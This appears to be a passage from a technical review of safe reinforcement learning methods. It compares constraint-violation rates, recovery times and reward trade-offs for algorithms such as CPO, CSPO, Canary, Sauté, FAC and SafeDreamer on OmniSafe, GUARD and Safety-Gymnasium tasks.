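The experiments used 30 seeds on each of three reimplemented tasks. In EcoAnt, an ant's energy use counts as cost. PointGoal is a faster version of the Safety-Gymnasium task, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy squares. All three used ε = 0.02, with limits of 150, 100 and 5.5 respectively. The baselines included a version of CPO that counts bad episodes and CVaR-CPO, which limits the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes. The figures cover the second half of training.

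| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Seeds that met the 2% target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
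| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

Canary met the target in 82 of 90 runs, far more often than CPO. On PointGoal, though, CVaR-CPO met the target as often as Canary and earned 60% more reward.

Canary succeeds without satisfying its own constraint. Every seed on EcoAnt and PointGoal ended in violation of the Cantelli expression, which requires the policy to be 7 standard deviations below the limit. The median policy was 6.1 below on EcoAnt and 5.0 below on PointGoal. At 5.0, the inequality guarantees only that at most 3.8% of episodes exceed the limit, but the true rate was much lower because the bound is so conservative. Canary thus overshoots as CPO does, but it has a safety margin that absorbs the overshoot, while CPO targeted exactly 2% with no margin. Running CPO with a stricter target would show how much of Canary's advantage comes from the margin alone.

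### Adjusting the correction to the slope of the cost

CSPO, presented at ICML in 2026, modifies PPO-Lagrangian. An ordinary multiplier gives cost the same weight whether a small change in the network's parameters alters the cost a lot or hardly at all. CSPO measures this sensitivity as the length of the cost gradient, ‖∇g‖, where g is the excess over the limit. To a first approximation, the shortest parameter change that removes the excess has length g/‖∇g‖. CSPO therefore gives cost the weight

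λ + α·max(0, g)/‖∇g‖²

where λ is the ordinary multiplier and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess to remove. For an excess of 10 and α = 0.3, the extra weight is 0.75 if the gradient has length 2 and 0.03 if it has length 10. Where the cost is steep, a small correction is enough and a large one would overshoot.

This is another form of proportional control, like the PID and augmented Lagrangian updates, with a gain that depends on the slope. It acts only when the policy is over the limit, so it should do more to shorten violations than to prevent them. The theory likewise guarantees a falling cost only while the excess is above a threshold proportional to 1/α.

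*CSPO* compares its method with eleven others on five velocity and four navigation tasks, using five seeds and 10 million steps. CSPO ended within the cost limit of 25 on all nine tasks. PPO-Lagrangian ended within the limit on five tasks and exceeded it by less than 2 on three others. Its only clear violation was on Swimmer, where its cost was 30.5. CSPO also earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on eight tasks. But C-TRPO earned 37% more reward than CSPO on HalfCheetah at about the same cost.

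The larger differences appeared during training. For each family of tasks, the next table shows the average number of epochs over the limit and the average length of a violation, in epochs. An epoch here is 20,000 steps. APPO is PPO with an augmented Lagrangian and no adjustment for slope.

| Method | Navigation: epochs over | Navigation: epochs to recover | Velocity: epochs over | Velocity: epochs to recover |
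|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 101 | 3.9 | 59 | 5.0 |
| APPO | 134 | 4.7 | 102 | 4.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 137 | 7.8 | 97 | 15.9 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 131 | 7.5 | 122 | 9.4 |
| CUP | 126 | 10.4 | 87 | 24.1 |
| FOCOPS | 189 | 20.5 | 101 | 31.9 |

If these counts cover the last 350 of the 500 epochs, as the paper's frequency measure does, CSPO's average cost exceeded the limit in 29% of those epochs on navigation tasks, compared with 39% for PPO-Lagrangian. CSPO violated the limit less often, but its violations continued after the early learning was over.

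APPO recovered nearly as fast as CSPO on navigation tasks and slightly faster on velocity tasks, so most of the gain in recovery speed seems to come from having an immediate penalty. CSPO spent fewer epochs over the limit than APPO on every task, which may be the benefit of adjusting for slope. But other differences between the methods could also explain this. APPO's penalty can start before the policy reaches the limit, and its strength was the same on all tasks, while CSPO used α = 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for velocity. Running CSPO with the slope factor fixed at 1 would show whether the slope adjustment helps. CSPO was similarly safe when an automatic rule set α, so the result probably doesn't depend on careful tuning of α.

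### When inventors run the baselines

A new method can look safer because its inventors ran the older ones badly, and PPO-Lagrangian's results vary enough between papers for this to matter. On the Hopper velocity task, it earned a reward of 240 in the runs of Milosevic and colleagues, 607 in those for *CSPO*, and 1,683 in those of Spoor and colleagues, who were not promoting a rival method. Spoor and colleagues trained a larger network for longer, so the gap may not be due to carelessness. Still, beating a PPO-Lagrangian run that earns 240 is weak evidence that a method would beat the algorithm at its best. CPO's results are more consistent, at 1,696 and 1,639 on Hopper in the two recent papers and 20.4 and 22.6 on PointGoal, so comparisons with CPO are more trustworthy.

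Even identical settings can favour one method. Yang and colleagues gave all their trust-region methods δ = 0.0001, a hundredth of the value that Achiam and colleagues used. The length of CPO's recovery step is proportional to √δ, so each recovery step was ten times shorter. PCPO's projection has no such cap and can try to remove the whole excess in one step. The setting may explain part of PCPO's large advantage, which did not reappear on navigation tasks in the later comparisons. Zhang and colleagues had already remarked in 2020 that PCPO's published results do not consistently beat CPO's.

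The Canary paper was more generous in tuning a competing method. It searched at least twelve configurations per task for a Lagrangian baseline that limits cost in the worst episodes, and did no search for Canary, CPO or CVaR-CPO. But it also chose cost limits at which Canary's demanding constraint could in principle be met, and used tasks that no other group has used in this form.

*CSPO* independently tested C-TRPO as one of its baselines. C-TRPO ended within the limit on all five velocity tasks, with costs between 15 and 23, and on one of four navigation tasks. Its final cost was lower than CPO's in the same runs on Ant, Humanoid and Hopper but higher on three of the four navigation tasks, and it earned less reward than CPO on all four navigation tasks. Two groups have therefore found that C-TRPO ends with lower costs than CPO on most velocity tasks, and neither found a consistent benefit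 on navigation tasks. *CSPO* did not measure C-TRPO's violations during training, so the evidence for the 74% reduction in regret still comes only from its inventors' runs. The reduction is believable because the effect was large on three of four tasks and remained in the ablation without the 80% recovery rule.

FOCOPS and CUP were no improvement in the same two papers. Both methods had more cost regret than CPO in one paper and the slowest recoveries in the other.

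CSPO's and Canary's advantages have each been shown in only one paper so far. The evidence that CSPO recovers faster is stronger than the evidence that it reaches lower final costs. On CarButton, for example, violations lasted 4.5 epochs with CSPO (standard deviation 0.3 between seeds) and 11.8 epochs with PPO-Lagrangian (standard deviation 3.5). Their final costs were 23.4 and 25.8, a difference that could easily disappear with five different seeds.

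## How often is near-zero violation reached, and what does it cost in reward?

Model-free methods seldom reach near-zero violation except on velocity tasks, where they give up little extra reward to do so. If "near zero" means an average episodic cost below 1, OmniSafe's benchmark has 11 such results out of 224, all on velocity tasks. The lowest cost on a navigation task was 2.14, from TRPO-Simmer on PointButton1. Its return was −1.36, compared with 27.0 for unconstrained PPO and about zero for a robot that never moves.

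A cost below 1 means fewer than one unsafe step per episode on average, less than 4% of the usual allowance. This is still lenient, since a policy that touches a hazard for one step in nine out of ten episodes has a cost of 0.9. It is also hard to verify. If a policy has no violations in 50 test episodes, up to 5.8% of its episodes could still contain one, at 95% confidence. If 5.8% did, and each had a cost of 157, like the bad episodes in Wagner and colleagues' runs on the Circle task, the policy's true average cost would be about 9.

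### Near-zero results in OmniSafe and GUARD

OmniSafe's methods all trained with a limit of 25, so most had no reason to go much lower. These are the 11 results below 1:

| Velocity task | Method | Cost | Share of PPO's reward | Share of PPO-Lagrangian's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO with early termination | 0.23 | 47% | 86% |
| Ant | TRPO with early termination | 0.40 | 51% | 94% |
| HalfCheetah | TRPO with early termination | 0.06 | 37% | 87% |
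| Hopper | PPO with early termination | 0.77 | 70% | 171% |
| Hopper | TRPO with early termination | 0.42 | 70% | 171% |
| Humanoid | PPO with early termination | 0.00 | 69% | 95% |
| Humanoid | TRPO with early termination | 0.00 | 69% | 96% |
| Humanoid | CPO | 0.18 | 71% | 98% |
| Humanoid | PCPO | 0.24 | 64% | 88% |
| Swimmer | PPO-Simmer | 0.98 | 65% | 120% |
| Swimmer | TRPO-Simmer | 0.00 | 43% | 79% |

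These policies earned at most 21% less reward than PPO-Lagrangian. On Hopper they earned far more, though PPO-Lagrangian did badly there. They trail PPO by more, but most of that gap comes from obeying the speed limit at all, which PPO-Lagrangian also has to do.

None of the 128 results on navigation tasks has a cost below 1. The five lowest costs, between 2.1 and 9.0, all come from Button tasks on which the robot earned a negative return. Among policies that earned at least half of PPO's reward, the lowest cost was 18.0, from TRPO with early termination on CarGoal1.

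GUARD is a stricter test because Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit to zero for every safe method. Of 315 results, 36 have a cost below 1, but 28 of those come from the drone, which rarely met a hazard under any method. Even unconstrained TRPO's cost with the drone was below 1 in three of the five settings and about 1.7 in the other two.

Seven of the remaining eight are on the Defense task, where the robot must prevent moving targets from entering a protected circle. Six of those seven policies earned negative rewards, far below TRPO's. The exception was TRPO-Lagrangian with a three-jointed arm, which had a cost of 0.80, compared with 22.1 for TRPO, and earned 89% of TRPO's reward. The eighth result came from the same arm on the Goal task, where the policy earned 21% of TRPO's reward.

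### Giving each episode a budget

Nine of OmniSafe's 11 near-zero results come from methods that give each episode a cost budget. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, take the constraint out of the optimisation problem and build it into the task. Leaving out discounting, the method works like this:

1. Each episode starts with a full budget, here 25.
2. Every unsafe step uses up one unit, and the agent observes the share that remains. After five unsafe steps, that share is 0.8.
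3. While some budget remains, the agent earns the ordinary reward. Once the budget is gone, it receives a fixed low reward at every step.

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) set that fixed reward to −0.2 when running Sauté as a baseline. An agent that uses up its budget by step 200 of 1,000 then loses 160 over the rest of the episode, several times the total reward PPO gets on a navigation task. Sauté needs no multiplier, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on the modified task. Because the agent observes its budget, one policy can adapt to different limits.

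Simmer, from *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), keeps the budget in the observations but gradually raises it to the target during training. The budget is therefore strictest early on, when the agent knows least about the hazards. OmniSafe's versions adjust the budget with a PID controller.

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) uses early termination, which ends an episode when its cost budget is used up, so the agent loses any reward it could still have earned. The paper presents this as equivalent to the constrained problem, with the same optimal policy. That can't hold in general when the limit applies to average cost. A policy whose episodes alternate between costs of 0 and 50 satisfies an average limit of 25, yet early termination would cut off every second episode. An agent that keeps being cut off also rarely sees the later part of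 its task, a problem the paper tries to reduce with what it calls context models.

The next table compares the three approaches in OmniSafe. PPO's returns on the four Button tasks ranged from 17.5 to 27.0.

| Method | Velocity: cost below 1 (of 6) | Navigation: cost at 25 or below (of 8) | Returns on the four Button tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Sauté | 0 | 6 | −1.9 to −1.4 |
| TRPO-Sauté | 0 | 5 | −3.1 to −2.0 |
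| PPO-Simmer | 1 | 4 | −2.0 to −0.6 |
| TRPO-Simmer | 1 | 6 | −1.7 to −1.0 |
| PPO with early termination | 3 | 8 | 4.5 to 7.5 |
| TRPO with early termination | 4 | 8 | 4.3 to 9.5 |

Sauté and Simmer give the agent no reason to keep its cost below the budget. On every velocity task except Swimmer, Simmer's costs settled between 11 and 17, mostly with a standard deviation below 1. These costs are well under the limit of 25 but not near zero. It is unclear why both Simmer versions ended much lower on Swimmer.

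Early termination probably gets closer to zero violation because an agent running just above the speed limit uses up the whole budget in 25 steps, which ends the episode. To earn reward for the full 1,000 steps, it must stay below the limit almost all the time, and the safest way to do that is to run somewhat slower than the limit.

Each early-termination method has a cost of exactly 25.00, with a standard deviation of 0.00, on five of the eight navigation tasks. This means that the software stopped every test episode on those tasks at the robot's 25th unsafe step. These results count as satisfying the constraint, but the robot hasn't learned to avoid hazards well enough to finish an episode.

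Such a score also doesn't show how often the robot is unsafe while it runs. If the robot uses up its budget in 250 steps, it is unsafe in 10% of them, four times the usual rate. OmniSafe's table doesn't give episode lengths, so the actual rate is unknown. A hard cutoff may still be useful for a wheeled robot that can safely stop where it is, but a drone can't safely switch itself off in the air.

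Even so, these policies did more of the task than the others. One of the two early-termination methods earned the highest return of the 16 safe methods on each of the four Button tasks and both level-2 Goal tasks, even though its episodes were cut short. Those returns were only 24% to 35% of PPO's.

### When the limit itself is zero

The obvious way to ask for zero violation is to set the cost limit to zero. Since costs are never negative, an average of zero requires every episode to have zero cost. He, Zhao and Liu (2023) tried this in *AutoCost* with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on Safety Gym. Both methods brought the average cost down to 0.5 when that was the limit, but neither reached zero with a limit of zero, even after training had converged.

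When the cost limit is zero, a Lagrangian multiplier never falls, but it rises more slowly as the policy becomes safer, because each update adds only the average cost times the step size η. GUARD used η = 0.005 for TRPO-Lagrangian, so the multiplier rises by 0.02 per update at an average cost of 4, but by only 0.0005 at a cost of 0.1. At that slower rate, adding 1 to the multiplier would take 2,000 updates. GUARD trained most robots for only 200 updates, so the last few violations had almost no effect on the penalty.

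Rare violations also give the agent little to learn from. At an average cost of 0.1 per episode, a batch of 30 episodes contains about three unsafe steps out of 30,000. CPO has to estimate from those three steps how a change in the policy would affect cost. If a batch has no unsafe steps, the next update may send the robot back towards the hazards, as can happen with other on-policy methods.

He et al. also tried negative limits, which no policy can satisfy. CPO came close to zero violation at a limit of −0.1 and reached it at −1, but lost a great deal of reward. This is probably because even a batch without violations exceeds a negative limit, so CPO keeps reducing cost and rarely optimizes reward. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it did with a limit of zero. At an average cost of 5, lowering the limit from 0 to −1 makes the multiplier rise by 6η per update instead of 5η, which changes the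 penalty very little.

They then replaced the usual cost of 0 or 1 with a dense one, which gives a signal before anything goes wrong:

cost = max(0, previous distance to the nearest hazard − current distance)

Moving from a distance of 0.5 to 0.4 from a hazard incurs a cost of 0.1, and moving away incurs none. With this dense cost, PPO-Lagrangian reached nearly zero violation and kept a satisfactory reward. CPO quickly reached zero violation but lost reward, since the cost penalises even a safe path that passes near a hazard. This is fairly direct evidence that sparse costs, and not only the multiplier, keep PPO-Lagrangian from reaching zero violation.

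Since no hand-written cost suited both algorithms, He and colleagues searched for one automatically. Each candidate was a neural network with 41 parameters whose output they added to the ordinary cost. They trained both algorithms with each of 50 candidates, kept the five that led to the fewest violations, and randomly changed those to produce the next 50. Once more than five candidates reached zero violation, they chose among them by reward.

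They ran the search only on the Goal task, with the Point robot and with hazards as the only obstacles. Agents trained with the resulting cost reached zero violation on that task and on others with different robots, goals and obstacles, and earned about as much reward as the baselines. This is the best evidence that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian can reach zero violation and still perform the task. However, each environment had only one kind of obstacle, whereas Safety Gym's standard tasks mix several. The search also needed 100 training runs per generation, any of which could violate the constraint. GUARD, which Zhao and Liu also worked on later, didn't test the learned cost.

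### A separate constraint for every state

A single multiplier penalises cost equally everywhere, which can make the agent too cautious in open space and not cautious enough next to a hazard. State-wise methods are designed to keep the agent safe in each state separately.

GUARD includes three of them. Feasible Actor Critic (FAC) trains a network that outputs a different multiplier for each state. Safety Layer uses a linear model to predict the cost of each proposed action, and replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one predicted to be safe. Unrolling Safety Layer (USL) adjusts the action in small steps that reduce its predicted future cost. The table shows averages over nine robots on the Goal task with static hazards, and each method's near-zero results across GUARD's 45 settings.

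| Method | Average cost | Share of TRPO's reward | Costs below 1 (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, unconstrained | 10.3 | 100% | 3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4.1 | 61% | 6 |
| FAC | 5.3 | 78% | 7 |
| Safety Layer | 11.2 | 55% | 6 |
| USL | 8.1 | 90% | 3 |

FAC kept more reward than TRPO-Lagrangian but had a slightly higher cost. Its seven near-zero results are not a real advantage, because four came from the drone and three from Defense policies with very negative rewards.

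Safety Layer's average combines very different results for different robots. With the three-jointed arm, it cut the cost from 23.9 to 0.48 but kept only 21% of the reward. With the four-legged Ant robot, its cost was 46, compared with 8 for unconstrained TRPO. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the linear model, which can't describe how a legged body's actions lead to costs. Both layer methods also ran unconstrained for the first third of training to collect data for their cost predictions.

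FAC's balance between safety and reward varied between studies and seems to depend on its settings. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it had very low costs on CarGoal and PointButton but also very low rewards. Its multiplier, averaged over states, grew to nine times the single multiplier of the paper's own method. GUARD used a learning rate of only 0.0001 for FAC's multiplier network, which may have kept the penalties smaller.

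Multiplier networks also oscillate, according to Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. When the network raises the penalty for a hazard, it tends to raise it for safe places nearby too. Later training on other states can then erase a penalty that the agent still needs. Their method, SAC-ALaM, adds a squared penalty and calculates a target for the multiplier in each state:

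target = max(0, λ(x) + ρ·F(x))

F(x) is the predicted discounted cost from state x onwards, and ρ is the strength of the squared penalty. With λ = 1, ρ = 2 and F = 0.5, the target is 2. The network learns to match these targets, as in ordinary supervised learning. In the usual method, an update meant for one state can change the multiplier for other states by the wrong amount.

F can't be negative, so under a strict requirement of F ≤ 0 these multipliers would never fall either. To avoid very cautious policies, Zhang and colleagues instead allow F to reach 0.1, so the multiplier can fall in states where F is below 0.1. With their discount factor of 0.99, a policy that steadily takes one unsafe step per 1,000 would have F = 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1. SAC-ALaM therefore aims for roughly the same level of safety as an episodic cost of 1.

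SAC-ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost among eight methods tested on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including Goal, Button, Circle and velocity tasks, with five seeds and 4 million steps. SAC with a single multiplier and SAC with an ordinary multiplier network oscillated strongly. PID and augmented versions with a single multiplier were steadier but often had lower returns. On harder tasks such as Button, the other methods either violated the constraint badly or became too conservative to perform well.

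The same method trained by ordinary gradient ascent oscillated more, which supports the new way of updating the network. It is harder to tell how often SAC-ALaM's cost falls below 1, because Zhang and colleagues show the costs as curves, and their summary rescales each task so that the best and worst methods mark the ends of the range. A method can have the lowest possible score on that scale and still have a cost well above zero. Their convergence proof doesn't resolve this, since it assumes that reward is concave and future cost convex in the policy, and that the networks make no approximation error.

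### SafeDreamer's near-zero costs

The evidence for near-zero cost on navigation tasks is stronger for SafeDreamer than for any of the methods above. SafeDreamer learns a world model, a set of networks that predict future observations, rewards and costs. In one version, the agent plans before every action. It samples 500 sequences of 15 actions, predicts their results, and scales each predicted cost up to the length of an episode. It keeps the sequences with the highest predicted reward among those that stay within the cost limit, or those with the lowest predicted cost if too few are safe. It then samples new sequences close to the ones it kept. After six rounds, it carries out one action. A faster version, BSRP-Lag, uses an augmented Lagrangian to train a policy on sequences generated by the world model.

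Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera images, using five runs of 2 million steps. They report nearly zero cost on tasks such as PointGoal1 and PointPush1, with as much reward as DreamerV3, a similar method that ignores cost. Across the five tasks, the BSRP-Lag version of SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe world-model method, at 94.3% less cost. That percentage alone doesn't establish near-zero cost, because on a single task it would bring the cost below 1 only if LAMBDA's cost was below about 17.5.

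SafeDreamer reports exact costs for three further driving tasks. On FormulaOne, a camera-based racing task from Safety-Gymnasium, SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag variant had a cost of 0.43, compared with 56.4 for DreamerV3, and earned 79% of DreamerV3's reward. On Car-Racing, which counts skidding as a cost, it had a cost of 0.04 and earned 98% of DreamerV3's reward. On MetaDrive, a traffic simulator, the car always reached its destination, but its cost was 2.2. Only the FormulaOne and Car-Racing results meet the definition of near zero.

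Huang and colleagues' main Safety-Gymnasium results are hard to compare with those of OmniSafe because the agent's observations differ. Huang and colleagues gave the agent front and rear camera views, and on the tasks without images they changed the observations to make them easier for a world model to learn. They say all their experiments used identical settings, so the baselines presumably had the same help, but the PPO-Lagrangian and CPO scores published in other papers come from the standard observations.

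On the tasks without images, SafeDreamer also calculates cost from the observation its model predicts. This appears to require knowing the rule that turns positions into costs, whereas PPO-Lagrangian has to learn from experience what is dangerous. Assuming the rule is known may be reasonable for a robot whose designer knows what counts as a collision, but it almost entirely removes the problem of sparse costs.

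The cost limit was zero on these tasks and 2 on the image tasks. With a limit of zero on the image tasks, even a tiny error in the predicted cost would make every plan look unsafe and make the planner far too cautious. BSRP-Lag could use a limit of zero on some of them, but needed more data.

Further experiments suggest that accurate prediction matters as much as the cost limit. When Huang and colleagues stopped training the world model to reconstruct camera images, the cost on PointGoal1 did not fall. Giving more weight to the rare unsafe steps when training the cost predictor seemed to help. On the same task, lowering BSRP-Lag's cost limit brought the cost closer to zero but tended to reduce the reward.
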